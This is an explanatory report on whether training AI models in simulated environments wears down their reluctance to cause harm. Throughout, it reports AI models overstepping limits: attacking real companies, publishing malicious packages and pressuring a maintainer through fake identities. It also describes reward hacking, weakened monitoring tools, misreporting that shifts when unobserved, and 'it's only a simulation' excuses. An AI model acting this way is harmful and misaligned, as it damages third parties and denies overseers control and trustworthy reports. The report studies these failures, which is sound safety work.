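Some evidence suggests that the effects are stronger in more capable models. Emergent misalignment was nearly absent in weaker models, and the teaching examples had a slight effect on GPT-4.1 but almost none on GPT-4o. In the study of what role-playing models believe, broader character training began to change a model's view of the world only in the larger of the models tested. A more capable model may be better at inferring what kind of assistant, good or bad, would have written its training examples. This explanation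 fits the large benefit of good stories for Claude, and Hu and colleagues' finding that reasoning about reward increased more in larger models.

Commercial models also get far more safety training after they learn from stories, and such training weakened most of the harmful effects in the studies that included it. A commercial model trained partly on violent novels may therefore not stop refusing harmful requests as often as an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to play Freddy Krueger. None of these experiments compared a large general assistant trained on violent stories with a copy trained on harmless ones, so the size of any drop in refusals is unknown.

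## Reinforcement learning in simulated environments

Fine-tuning trains a model on existing examples, whereas reinforcement learning rewards the model's own actions. Reinforcement learning on artificial tasks is the closest thing in AI training to the army's pop-up targets.

### Why agents practise on mock systems

Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that agents are trained in about a million environments and says that reinforcement learning now generally uses more computing power than the original training on text. One recent model, Beam, made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks. Developers could not run a half-trained agent that many times on real companies' servers or customers' accounts. Mistakes in a mock system don't hurt anyone, and developers can run thousands of copies of the system, reset them after each attempt and check the results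 automatically.

In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model attempts the same task several times and training compares the scores. If attempt *i* earns reward *rᵢ*, its advantage is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *m*) / *s*,

where *m* is the group's average reward and *s* its standard deviation. Training makes the behaviour in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the behaviour in attempts with a negative one less likely.

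Suppose a model trained with GRPO makes five attempts at a coding task that is impossible to solve honestly. Four attempts fail honestly and score 0, while one cheats and scores 1. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the cheating attempt has an advantage of 2 and each honest failure has an advantage of −0.5. Training then both encourages cheating and discourages honest failure. If none of the five attempts cheats, they all score 0 and the task has no effect on the model. A strong initial reluctance to cheat can therefore protect a model during training, because GRPO can only reinforce behavior that appears in the attempts.

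### Practice with simulated patients

Useful skills carry over from one artificial setting to another. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) used simulated patients to train Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to conduct a patient's first psychiatric interview. An automated grader scored the conversations for diagnosis, communication and safety.

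To test the result, 32 psychiatrists role-played patients in text conversations with the trained model and with the original model, which was given the same instructions. Another 15 psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which model produced them. The trained model scored higher in 46 of 60 matched pairs (76.7%).

This shows that practice with artificial patients improved the model's conversations with people. But the psychiatrists were acting too, so the study didn't test whether the improvement would extend to real patients. Some of the improvement may come from longer interviews, since the trained model typically took 60 turns and the original took eight. The largest gains were in taking a patient's history, where extra questions help.

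The safety results are more relevant to desensitization. The researchers wrote 256 simulated cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. The trained model underestimated the urgency of acute risks in 12.9% of them, compared with 30.5% for the original model, so practice on simulated patients had made it more careful. It was still far from ready for clinical use. In a separate set of simulated interviews, it omitted at least one critical question 60.6% of the time.

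### When practice rewards cheating

The psychiatric training rewarded roughly what its designers wanted, but flawed tasks can teach a model reward hacking instead. Anthropic had studied how reward hacking could develop into more serious misconduct before a 2025 experiment provided an example.

According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to share its developers' values, although nobody had trained it to deceive.

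When the researchers asked the model to help write code for their own safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in ordinary chat, but it still misbehaved in programming tasks.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the spread of misbehaviour with the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that cheating was the way to pass. They averaged ten measures of misbehaviour. In one staged scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules so that the firm would expand the AI's role.

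Misbehaviour rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to, which makes it less likely that reinforcement learning itself was responsible. The coding tasks had no victims, so the models can't have become used to hurting people. Training on one kind of bad conduct had made other kinds more likely, as with the insecure code in the fine-tuning experiments.

Habits also spread from some tasks to others in the training of commercial models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, started addressing notes to "the reviewer". Some training tasks mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes in tasks that didn't. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove this and another unwanted habit. Writing such notes is harmless, but a dangerous habit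 could spread in the same way.

### How inoculation prompting works

Inoculation prompting tries to keep an unwanted behaviour from spreading by asking for it during training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a fine-tuning experiment in which every example answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. A developer who wants only the capitals leaves the answers unchanged but adds the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to each example, then removes it after training. In tests, the model answered in English and often used capitals.

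Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising to the model, so training has less to change. If the model is choosing between just two languages, each example pushes it toward Spanish in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability it already gives to Spanish. If *p* is 1% without the instruction and 95% with it, 1 − *p* falls from 0.99 to 0.05, and the push is about a twentieth as strong. The instruction doesn't mention capital letters, so the model still has to learn to use them.

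The same method works on emergent misalignment. The researchers added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three training datasets that normally cause it, including one of insecure code. This almost eliminated the broad misbehaviour, though the models still learned to write insecure code. An instruction that mentioned writing code but not the flaws didn't help, so the effect depended on what the instruction said.

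Another experiment supports the explanation more directly. The researchers used an instruction that would bring out a trait only if the model had learned an invented fact, for example that a character called Alice always writes in capitals. The instruction worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned the fact.

A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models with a reward that favoured answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the models afterwards were barely briefer than before but kept nearly all the playfulness. How strongly an instruction brought out a trait in the original model helped predict the effect of training. If the instruction brought out more of the trait than the reward favoured, training could push the model away from that trait.

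To inoculate a model during reinforcement learning, researchers tell it that cheating is allowed. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, this sharply reduced deception and sabotage, while strict warnings against cheating made them worse. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has since used the method in training Claude as a precaution against undetected cheating. In Jose and Stastny's replication, inoculated models learned to cheat but misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to. However, they mention another replication that found no measurable benefit.

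### Why permission might help

At least for cheating on code, the inoculated models' results are strong evidence against the simplest version of the desensitization theory, in which practice alone wears down a model's reluctance to do wrong. These models practised the same cheating for the same rewards, but with permission. If the theory were right, permission should have made no difference or made things worse, but it made things better.

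The effect most likely depends on what the cheating implies about the model. A model that cheats despite a warning is breaking a rule to earn reward, and training strengthens whatever led it to do that, whereas a model that cheats with permission is following instructions. The teaching control in the fine-tuning experiments worked in much the same way. This explanation fits Tan and colleagues' account, because permission makes the cheating less surprising without requiring any change in how the model treats rules in general.

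The permission seems to work only if it is present during reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny tried giving it beforehand, by training models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The models came to approve of hacking and defended it when challenged. After reinforcement learning, though, the four runs with these models scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without the documents or permission.

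If the documents had no effect, there would be a 1 in 126 chance that the four highest scores all came from those runs. The models had also shown some extra misbehaviour before learning to hack, mostly in the monitoring scenario, but their later scores were higher even with that scenario excluded. Jose and Stastny think the documents may have strengthened the models' association between hacking and misconduct. So even if a model describes cheating in a simulation as harmless, we can't infer from that how practising it will affect the model.

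Inoculated models can also misbehave under certain prompts. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still cause broad misbehaviour, though they had never trained it with that sentence. The role-play instruction that Dubiński and colleagues tried had a similar weakness.

This would be a serious drawback if the permission were based on the setting being unreal. A model told throughout training that harmful acts are fine because everything is simulated might become dangerous mainly when it mistook a real system for a simulation, and ordinary tests of its behavior might never reveal this. None of these experiments included that instruction, so this is only a hypothesis.

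### A model trained to seek reward

Anthropic trained a Claude Opus model on 80 real training environments with known loopholes to see what would happen if many training tasks rewarded cheating. Models had already cheated in some of these environments during real training runs, and quality reviews had found the loopholes in the others. The resulting model strongly pursued high scores. In simulations, it attacked its developer's systems and those of other companies, tampered with its reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons.

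In a later assessment, Anthropic ran a simplified replica of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent had a security exercise it couldn't complete honestly, and the instructions said that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, while eight other Claude models, including the released Opus 4.8, never did.

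The confidence interval for the 38% is about 26% to 52%, which is consistent with around 50 runs. If each of the other models also had around 50 runs, its true attack rate could be as high as about 6% even though it never attacked. The difference is still large enough to strongly suggest that the reward-hacking training made the model more willing to attack.

The experiment shows that rewarded cheating can lead to actions much more harmful than those the model practised. But another AI system simulated the company, so the experiment doesn't show what the model would do to a real one. Every environment in the special training also had known loopholes, whereas Anthropic's ordinary training had a smaller share of defective tasks. In April 2026, though, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments for some kind of problem and removed them until it had fixed them.

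The model may also have gained a motive to cause harm rather than lost a reluctance to do so. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what a grader will reward. A model can learn a trick for passing tests without reasoning about the grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave well if it expects good behaviour to score highly.

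To measure reward-seeking, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders preferred a certain coding style and users disliked it, while the other learned the reverse. The grader gap is

(rate of that style in the first copy) − (rate in the second).

If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users instead would have a negative gap.

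The gap tended to grow over an OpenAI reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. The model's honesty also came to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that another team had trained to reward hack, the average gap was 86 points for one coding style, compared with 33 in the original. But vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), which tried to replicate the growth during training with the open model Olmo 3, found no such effect.

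Whether a situation is graded may affect a reward-seeking model's behavior more than whether it is real. Telling such a model that a hospital's server is real would not necessarily make it careful if it still expected a high score for finishing the task. This would look like desensitization, but the model might already recognize the harm, so the remedy would be to change what it pursues.

### How the environment changes the effect

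The same training method can have different effects in different environments. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on simulated users. An AI judge rewarded each answer according to how satisfied the user was likely to be. Half the users were open to good advice, while the rest wanted approval for choices such as taking up smoking to stay thin. The researchers measured how much more harmful the models' answers to the approval-seeking users were than their answers to the others.

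In an environment where the model acted as a therapist and its instructions described the user's vulnerability, larger models did less harm, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harmful exploitation. In two other environments, the model was a general assistant and had to infer what the user wanted from the way they wrote. Larger models did more harm in these two, with correlations of 0.81 for personal advice and 0.72 for political questions.

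The researchers changed parts of the environments and traced the reversal to features such as the model's role and how clearly the instructions identified the users it could exploit. This may be because larger models are more careful when their role makes the danger obvious, but are also better at working out what people want to hear. The exact correlations are uncertain because the study covered only 11 models from several families. Still, the results make it hard to defend any general claim that simulated practice makes models more or less harmful.

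Most standard safety tests also failed to predict which models would become harmful. The models' initial caution gave them some protection when they learned only from their own answers, as the GRPO example would suggest, but it could fail when training used answers from other sources.

Training in a wider variety of environments will not necessarily prevent bad habits from spreading. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler mathematical model.

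Training in more environments favours general strategies over tricks that work in only one. Suppose a model makes a million attempts during training, spread evenly across 100 environments. A trick specific to one environment can earn at most 10,000 rewards. With 100,000 environments, it can earn at most ten, which may be too few for the model to learn it. Working out what the grader rewards could succeed on all million attempts in either case. The general strategies could also include caution, if enough of the environments reward it.

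### What Anthropic found in its training records

In several incidents during tests in 2026, Claude models attacked real systems, and two of the models called the internet a simulation while doing so. Anthropic searched for signs that training had taught them this excuse, and found that during training, models sometimes justified reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on fake websites and applications by noting that they were in a simulation. This happened in about 0.025% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident.

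That is one episode in 4,000. At the same rate, a training run of 100 million attempts, the number Lambert reports for Beam, would include 25,000 such episodes. Most of the cases came from a group of tasks that required the model to operate a computer through its screen. Some of these tasks were defective and had no available solution, so the model tried things like guessing passwords or making up data. In one case, it found a colleague's payment card, noted that using it might be financial misuse, and went ahead because it was in a sandbox.

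Within the affected families of tasks, the rate fell from about 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training. If the excuse had consistently helped the model earn rewards, the rate should have risen, so the decline is evidence against the theory that training steadily strengthened the excuse. It doesn't rule out a lasting effect from the early episodes, and the model could have stopped writing the excuse down while continuing to act on it.

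Claude Opus 5 still used the excuse in 0.21% of these tasks late in training, slightly more often than Mythos 5. But it did much better than Mythos 5 in later tests for biased reasoning, Anthropic's term for interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action. How often a model uses the excuse late in training is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves later, perhaps because the excuse is only one form of a broader habit.

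Anthropic also looked for milder biased reasoning, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules. The rate fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training, and stayed fairly flat in several other models. The company found no single root cause. It suspects that reward hacking was the main reason Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in simulations more readily than newer models did, but it hasn't confirmed this.

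### How a reasonable belief can become dangerous

Mythos 5 was right when it called its training environments simulated. Anthropic suggests that models may learn to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so many of their training environments are artificial. They could learn this even if training never rewarded them for causing harm. They would then mistake real settings for simulations more often, rather than become desensitized to harm.

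Bayes' rule shows how strong such an assumption could be. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that its setting is simulated. It then sees something that is 50 times likelier on a real system than in a simulation, such as a live website with a recent security certificate. The new odds that the setting is real are

(1 / 99) × 50 = 50 / 99,

which corresponds to a probability of 50 / (50 + 99), or about 34%. A model that reasoned perfectly from those starting odds would still think a simulation more likely. A second independent clue of the same strength would raise the probability to about 96%. But clues are often related, and a good simulation may copy many of them, so two clues might be worth much less than this.

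A model trained almost entirely in simulations could also wrongly assume that it is probably still in one when a company deploys it on real systems. Developers could try to correct this by telling the model more accurately whether its environment is real, but users could then mislead it with false statements of the same kind.

A 66% chance of a simulation is in any case a poor reason to attack. Suppose completing the task is worth 1 point in a simulation, while the same action would do 100 points of damage to a real company. The expected value after the first clue is

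0.66 × 1 − 0.34 × 100 ≈ −33.

Even before that clue, when the chance of a simulation was 99%, the expected value of attacking was 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. With these numbers, a model that gave proper weight to real harm would never have attacked, and believing that the setting was probably simulated would not fully excuse a model that did. Anthropic similarly objects to the inference that aggressive acts are acceptable in simulations, because models may not be able to tell reliably whether they are in one.

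### Rewarding a model for stopping

One remedy is to reward restraint during training. Anthropic takes an ordinary training task, adds a legitimate obstacle that makes it impossible, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The company calls tasks that teach appropriate boundaries "alignment environments." In the earlier GRPO example, this approach would reward the four honest failures instead of the cheating attempt.

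Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with an early set of these environments and one without. There was weak evidence that the environments made the model lazier, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the environments a mistake and no longer believes they were a major cause of the laziness.

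It later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its reinforcement learning and continued training it with a larger and more diverse set of alignment environments. An AI grader then scored both versions for biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10.

| Version | Mean biased-reasoning score | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Midway through reinforcement learning | 5.2 | 6 |
| Continued with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |
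| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 | 4 |

The two finished versions started from the same point, so comparing them gives much better evidence than comparing different Claude models. Ordinary training lowered the mean score by 1.1 points, and training with more alignment environments lowered it by 2.4. Simulated practice can therefore reduce the tendency to explain away signs of real harm, if some of it rewards the model for stopping.

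The test used 12 scenarios that Anthropic designed to bring out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other models, so it may exaggerate how often the problem occurs in normal use. Repeating the training could give a somewhat different result. The scenarios were also simulated, so a lower score doesn't prove that the model would have stopped on a real system.

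## Incidents in which a test reached real systems

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real organizations during four sets of security tests. The prompts falsely stated that the models had no internet access. The models did real damage while believing, or at least saying, that they were in an exercise, so if believing that nothing is real makes models careless, these incidents should show it. Anthropic later reran parts of the transcripts with edited evidence, so the analysis doesn't have to rely only on the models' own explanations.

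The tests were capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. In each, a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, and none of the prompts listed which systems were off limits. The models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in released products, because the tests were meant to measure the models' abilities.

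*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic did the review after OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken out of a test environment. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), also from Anthropic, adds a fourth incident, from January, that the review had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

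### What the models did

Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its run failing to find the hidden text in its assigned target. It then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and attacked it. This happened in four runs. In the most aggressive of them, the model downloaded user records, deleted an account and collected private chats, stopping only when the company's server no longer responded.

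Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library that supplies most Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. It spent most of the run trying to get the account it needed, and looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that routinely check new packages. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.

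An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It looked for the target elsewhere and found the open internet. After running tests and writing about 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It then broke into a real company's system, which it mistook for a target meant for other contestants. Later it recognized the company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

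An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to quit, but the command for quitting didn't work, and it tried seven more times during the run. It also broke into an outside organization's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others, so most of the experiments concern the other three models.

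### Two explanations from Anthropic

In July, Anthropic treated the attacks mainly as honest mistakes, in which the models had misread the setting. It called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model during a test). The models' prompts contained false information, and their task was to attack something. Designers of such exercises also add realistic details on purpose, so a target that looks real may still be simulated.

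Even the July account had exceptions. Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that its target was real, and Anthropic said the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal regardless of what it believed.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and to recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

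These explanations predict different results when researchers change the evidence about whether the setting is real. If a mistaken belief caused the attacks, signs that the setting is real should stop them. If the belief was an excuse, such signs might change only what the model writes. A fully desensitized model would attack even after accepting that it would harm real people.

### What Mythos 5 could recognize

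Anthropic took the outputs of the commands Mythos 5 ran and showed each one, without the rest of the run, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies classified 79% of them as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only three outputs, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real.

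This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. The fresh copies had to answer a direct question, whereas Mythos 5 did not have to address it. They also saw the outputs without the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access. Mythos 5 had some reason to trust that statement, and a single realistic web page would not have been enough to refute it.

Mythos 5's handling of the evidence that accumulated over more than 1,800 actions is harder to defend. The model never systematically tested whether the internet was real. It took realistic details as signs of a very elaborate simulation, so more realism could only strengthen that theory. When security scanners installed its package, it assumed they were scripted actors.

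Early in the run, Mythos 5 had also correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, noticing that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". It reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay", but then decided that it was probably in a simulation. One reason was that it didn't recognize the authorities vouching for the sites' security certificates, although they were genuine. Another was that the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged.

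### What changed its behaviour

To test whether Mythos 5's beliefs about its environment drove the attack, Anthropic reran the model from two points in the transcript, one while it was exploring its surroundings and one just before it committed to the package plan. Anthropic added details, such as certificate information, that made the environment look more real or more fake.

At the second point, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of reruns without signs of a real system and 88% with them. But it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns, whether the added signs suggested a real system or a fake one, or no signs were added. At the earlier point, it did so in between 74% and 89% of reruns in all three conditions. In one rerun, the model wrote that it might be looking at the real package index and that it was "proceeding regardless".

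This is good evidence against the July account, at least for Mythos 5, but it doesn't show that the model was certain the harm was real. When Anthropic asked at the end of the reruns whether real people or systems might be affected, only 17% of answers after the realistic evidence acknowledged this, compared with 10% without any change, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The cues may therefore have made the model doubt that the situation was simulated without convincing it that the harm was real.

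Doubt about whether the target was real should still have been enough reason not to attack. In one exchange, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. In the earlier example, which weighed success in a simulation against damage to a real company, even a 1% chance of real damage was too high to justify attacking.

The researchers asked why it was proceeding. Mythos 5 answered that its 5% estimate had been "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. It also pointed out, fairly, that its next step was only to register an account. But in 56% of the cases where it had admitted some possibility of harm and the researchers challenged it, it retreated to saying that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7% of them.

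Some of these answers also depended on who would read them, though an honest report of the evidence shouldn't. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that operators would not see, and 13% of the time otherwise.

Measurements of Mythos 5's internal activity weakly support the idea that it had doubts it didn't express. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into written descriptions. Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to the environment as simulated, 44 (19%) had descriptions indicating that the environment was real. But the descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, and Anthropic considers these results inconclusive by themselves.

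When the researchers added a line to a command's output stating unambiguously that the server was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never went ahead with the original plan. In 22% of the reruns, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

A model that had stopped caring about real harm would have had no reason to do this. Mythos 5 still had some restraint, but it held back only when it was nearly certain that the systems were real, and even the weakest arguments for a simulation were enough for it to continue. It could have sincerely believed in the simulation, yet reached and protected that belief because it allowed it to keep working. Asking whether the model believed in the simulation or was only making an excuse is therefore misleading.

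### Erosion or commitment

Anthropic also paused the original Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect anything real. The share of answers acknowledging that they might peaked at about 88% around action 70, shortly after the model committed to its plan. It fell to about 60% by action 170 and about 15% by action 250, and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

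This resembles in-conversation erosion, but the decline was in Mythos 5's acknowledgement of harm, not in its refusals. The model had already chosen its plan when it was most willing to admit that the plan might do harm, so the later decline can't explain that choice. It may, however, have made the model less likely to abandon the plan before publishing.

Commitment fits the timing better. People often become more confident in a choice after making it, and Mythos 5 stopped admitting the main objection to its plan while it was working hard to carry the plan out. However, the model acknowledged harm only slightly less often right after a dangerous action (13%) than after other actions (17%), which is little evidence that each harmful step produced its own justification.

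Acknowledgement of harm also changed after compaction, in which software replaces earlier text with a summary once the transcript outgrows the context window. It fell almost to zero after the first compaction, around action 870. After the second, around action 1,690, it jumped to about 40% and then settled near 30%.

If a long record of harmful work had desensitized the model, removing most of that record should have helped both times. The summaries may explain the difference. A summary that presents the simulation as fact would keep that conclusion but omit the doubts about it, as the coding agents' notes in the memory experiments omitted the context of users' instructions. Researchers could test this by swapping the two summaries and asking the same question again.

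In another experiment, the researchers measured how quickly Mythos 5's own activity could outweigh an instruction. Near the points where the model took harmful actions, they inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Model turns since the reminder | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

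The fresh reminder worked well even though it didn't mention whether the environment was real, which is further evidence that Mythos 5 could still hold back. Three turns later, the same reminder was less than half as effective. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and also found it in the Opus 4.7 and research model transcripts.

The figures are all multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 reruns per condition. With so few reruns, the differences between one, two and three turns could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 90% to 40% is too large for that. If the turns after the reminder came from the original run, the model also saw a record of itself ignoring the instruction, which may have weakened the instruction's effect more than the delay did.

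Momentum counts as in-conversation erosion if it makes the model less willing to stop. But three turns is a very short time for repeated exposure to harm to have much effect. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of harmful activity from that of activity in general, because it has no control with an equally long run of harmless work after the reminder.

### Reality and permission

The research model stopped during the original incident, but when Anthropic reran it from the moment it recognized the real company, it backed away within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Its decision to stop had looked like the most encouraging event in the four incidents, and in July Anthropic said it was consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

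That doesn't necessarily mean the original outcome was a fluke. If each stretch of ten actions gave the model an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it would stop within *n* stretches would be

1 − (1 − 0.055)ⁿ,

which is about 49% after 12 stretches and 90% after 41. The model might therefore have stopped eventually, after doing much more damage. If its decisions weren't independent, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

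When the researchers then replaced the real company's name with a fictional one, the model never stopped. They also wrote the opening of the model's reasoning themselves. The model stopped every time when they wrote that the situation was real, 14% of the time when they wrote a neutral opening, and never when they wrote that the internet was simulated.

What this model believed, or at least said it believed, had a very strong effect on its behaviour. Mythos 5 differs less than it seems, because the realistic details it was shown mostly led it to write that the target might be real, and a plain statement that the target was real changed its behaviour too. Both models held back when it was clear that the target was real, but often carried on when they were unsure.

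The research model was also biased in deciding whether it was in a simulation. A separate copy judged that 66% of the evidence from the model's long deliberation pointed to the real internet, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. When the researchers replayed the deliberation, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation. Unlike Mythos 5, it readily admitted at least part of its bias afterwards.

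Much of that bias may have come from the model having no way to quit. Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then quit every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone, and 40% of the time within ten turns from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times, so it too might have caused no harm if the command had worked.

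Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that it was looking at a real website with real users. When asked, it said that the company was real 89% of the time, but also that it had permission to access the system 75% of the time. Its usual theory was that the organizers had made an arrangement with the company. This theory has some basis, since companies do hire people to attack their systems, and the company's permission makes those attacks legal. But Opus 4.7 failed by hardly ever checking. Its reasoning raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

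The researchers reran the model with different additions to the transcript and measured how often it interacted with the real company's site.

| Added to the transcript | Any action on the real site | Attempts to alter it, scan it or get past its login |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record of the company's long history | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
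| An operator's message prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made no clear difference, since Opus 4.7 already knew this, but evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference. The exercise had affected the model's judgment by making the attack seem authorized, even though the site was real.

The early Opus 4.6 made a similar assumption. It never described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, but it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning blocks. So the idea that nothing was real played little or no part in two of the four incidents. A test can also lead to harm by making a model think that someone has approved its actions, though people worried about desensitization tend to focus on unreality.

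### Replaying the problem in a simulation

Seven runs are too few to show how often a model would do such things. Anthropic therefore built a simulated version, a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Another AI system simulated the surrounding internet and tried to bring out bad behaviour. A run counted as severely harmful if the model did something like breaking into an outside system or deceiving a person.

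Mythos 5 did this in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model expressed some belief that the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

The serious flaw is that the models were right that the environment was simulated. An AI system had written the human messages, and nobody could be hurt. A model that noticed this may have played along without being willing to harm a real person, or behaved well because it recognized a safety test. The 82% therefore does not estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack real systems, even in the same kind of exercise.

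The results are still informative alongside the incidents, because Mythos 5 gave the same justification in the real run, where it was false. If a model causes harm whenever the world seems fake, its safety depends on how well it can tell whether the world is real, and the incident showed that it can judge this poorly. The newer models were less likely to conclude that they were in a simulation, and less likely to do harm when they did conclude it. Both changes would help in a real setting.

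The improvement isn't uniform, however. Anthropic also had different models continue the original transcripts for one turn. Opus 5 always declined to continue from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but it almost always went ahead from the point where the research model had begun attacking its neighbours. Because these models were continuing another model's work, the results may not reflect what they would do themselves.

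Simulated replications may also become less useful as models get better at recognizing them. Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The company's report gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, and the DeepMind experiments with Gemini showed that it could do either.

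### When nobody said the internet was off

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated company networks in July 2026. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. AISI's testers had deliberately given the models internet access to download tools, so the incident did not involve the misconfigured connection that complicates Anthropic's cases.

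Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it.

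Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) were affected. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. They weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.

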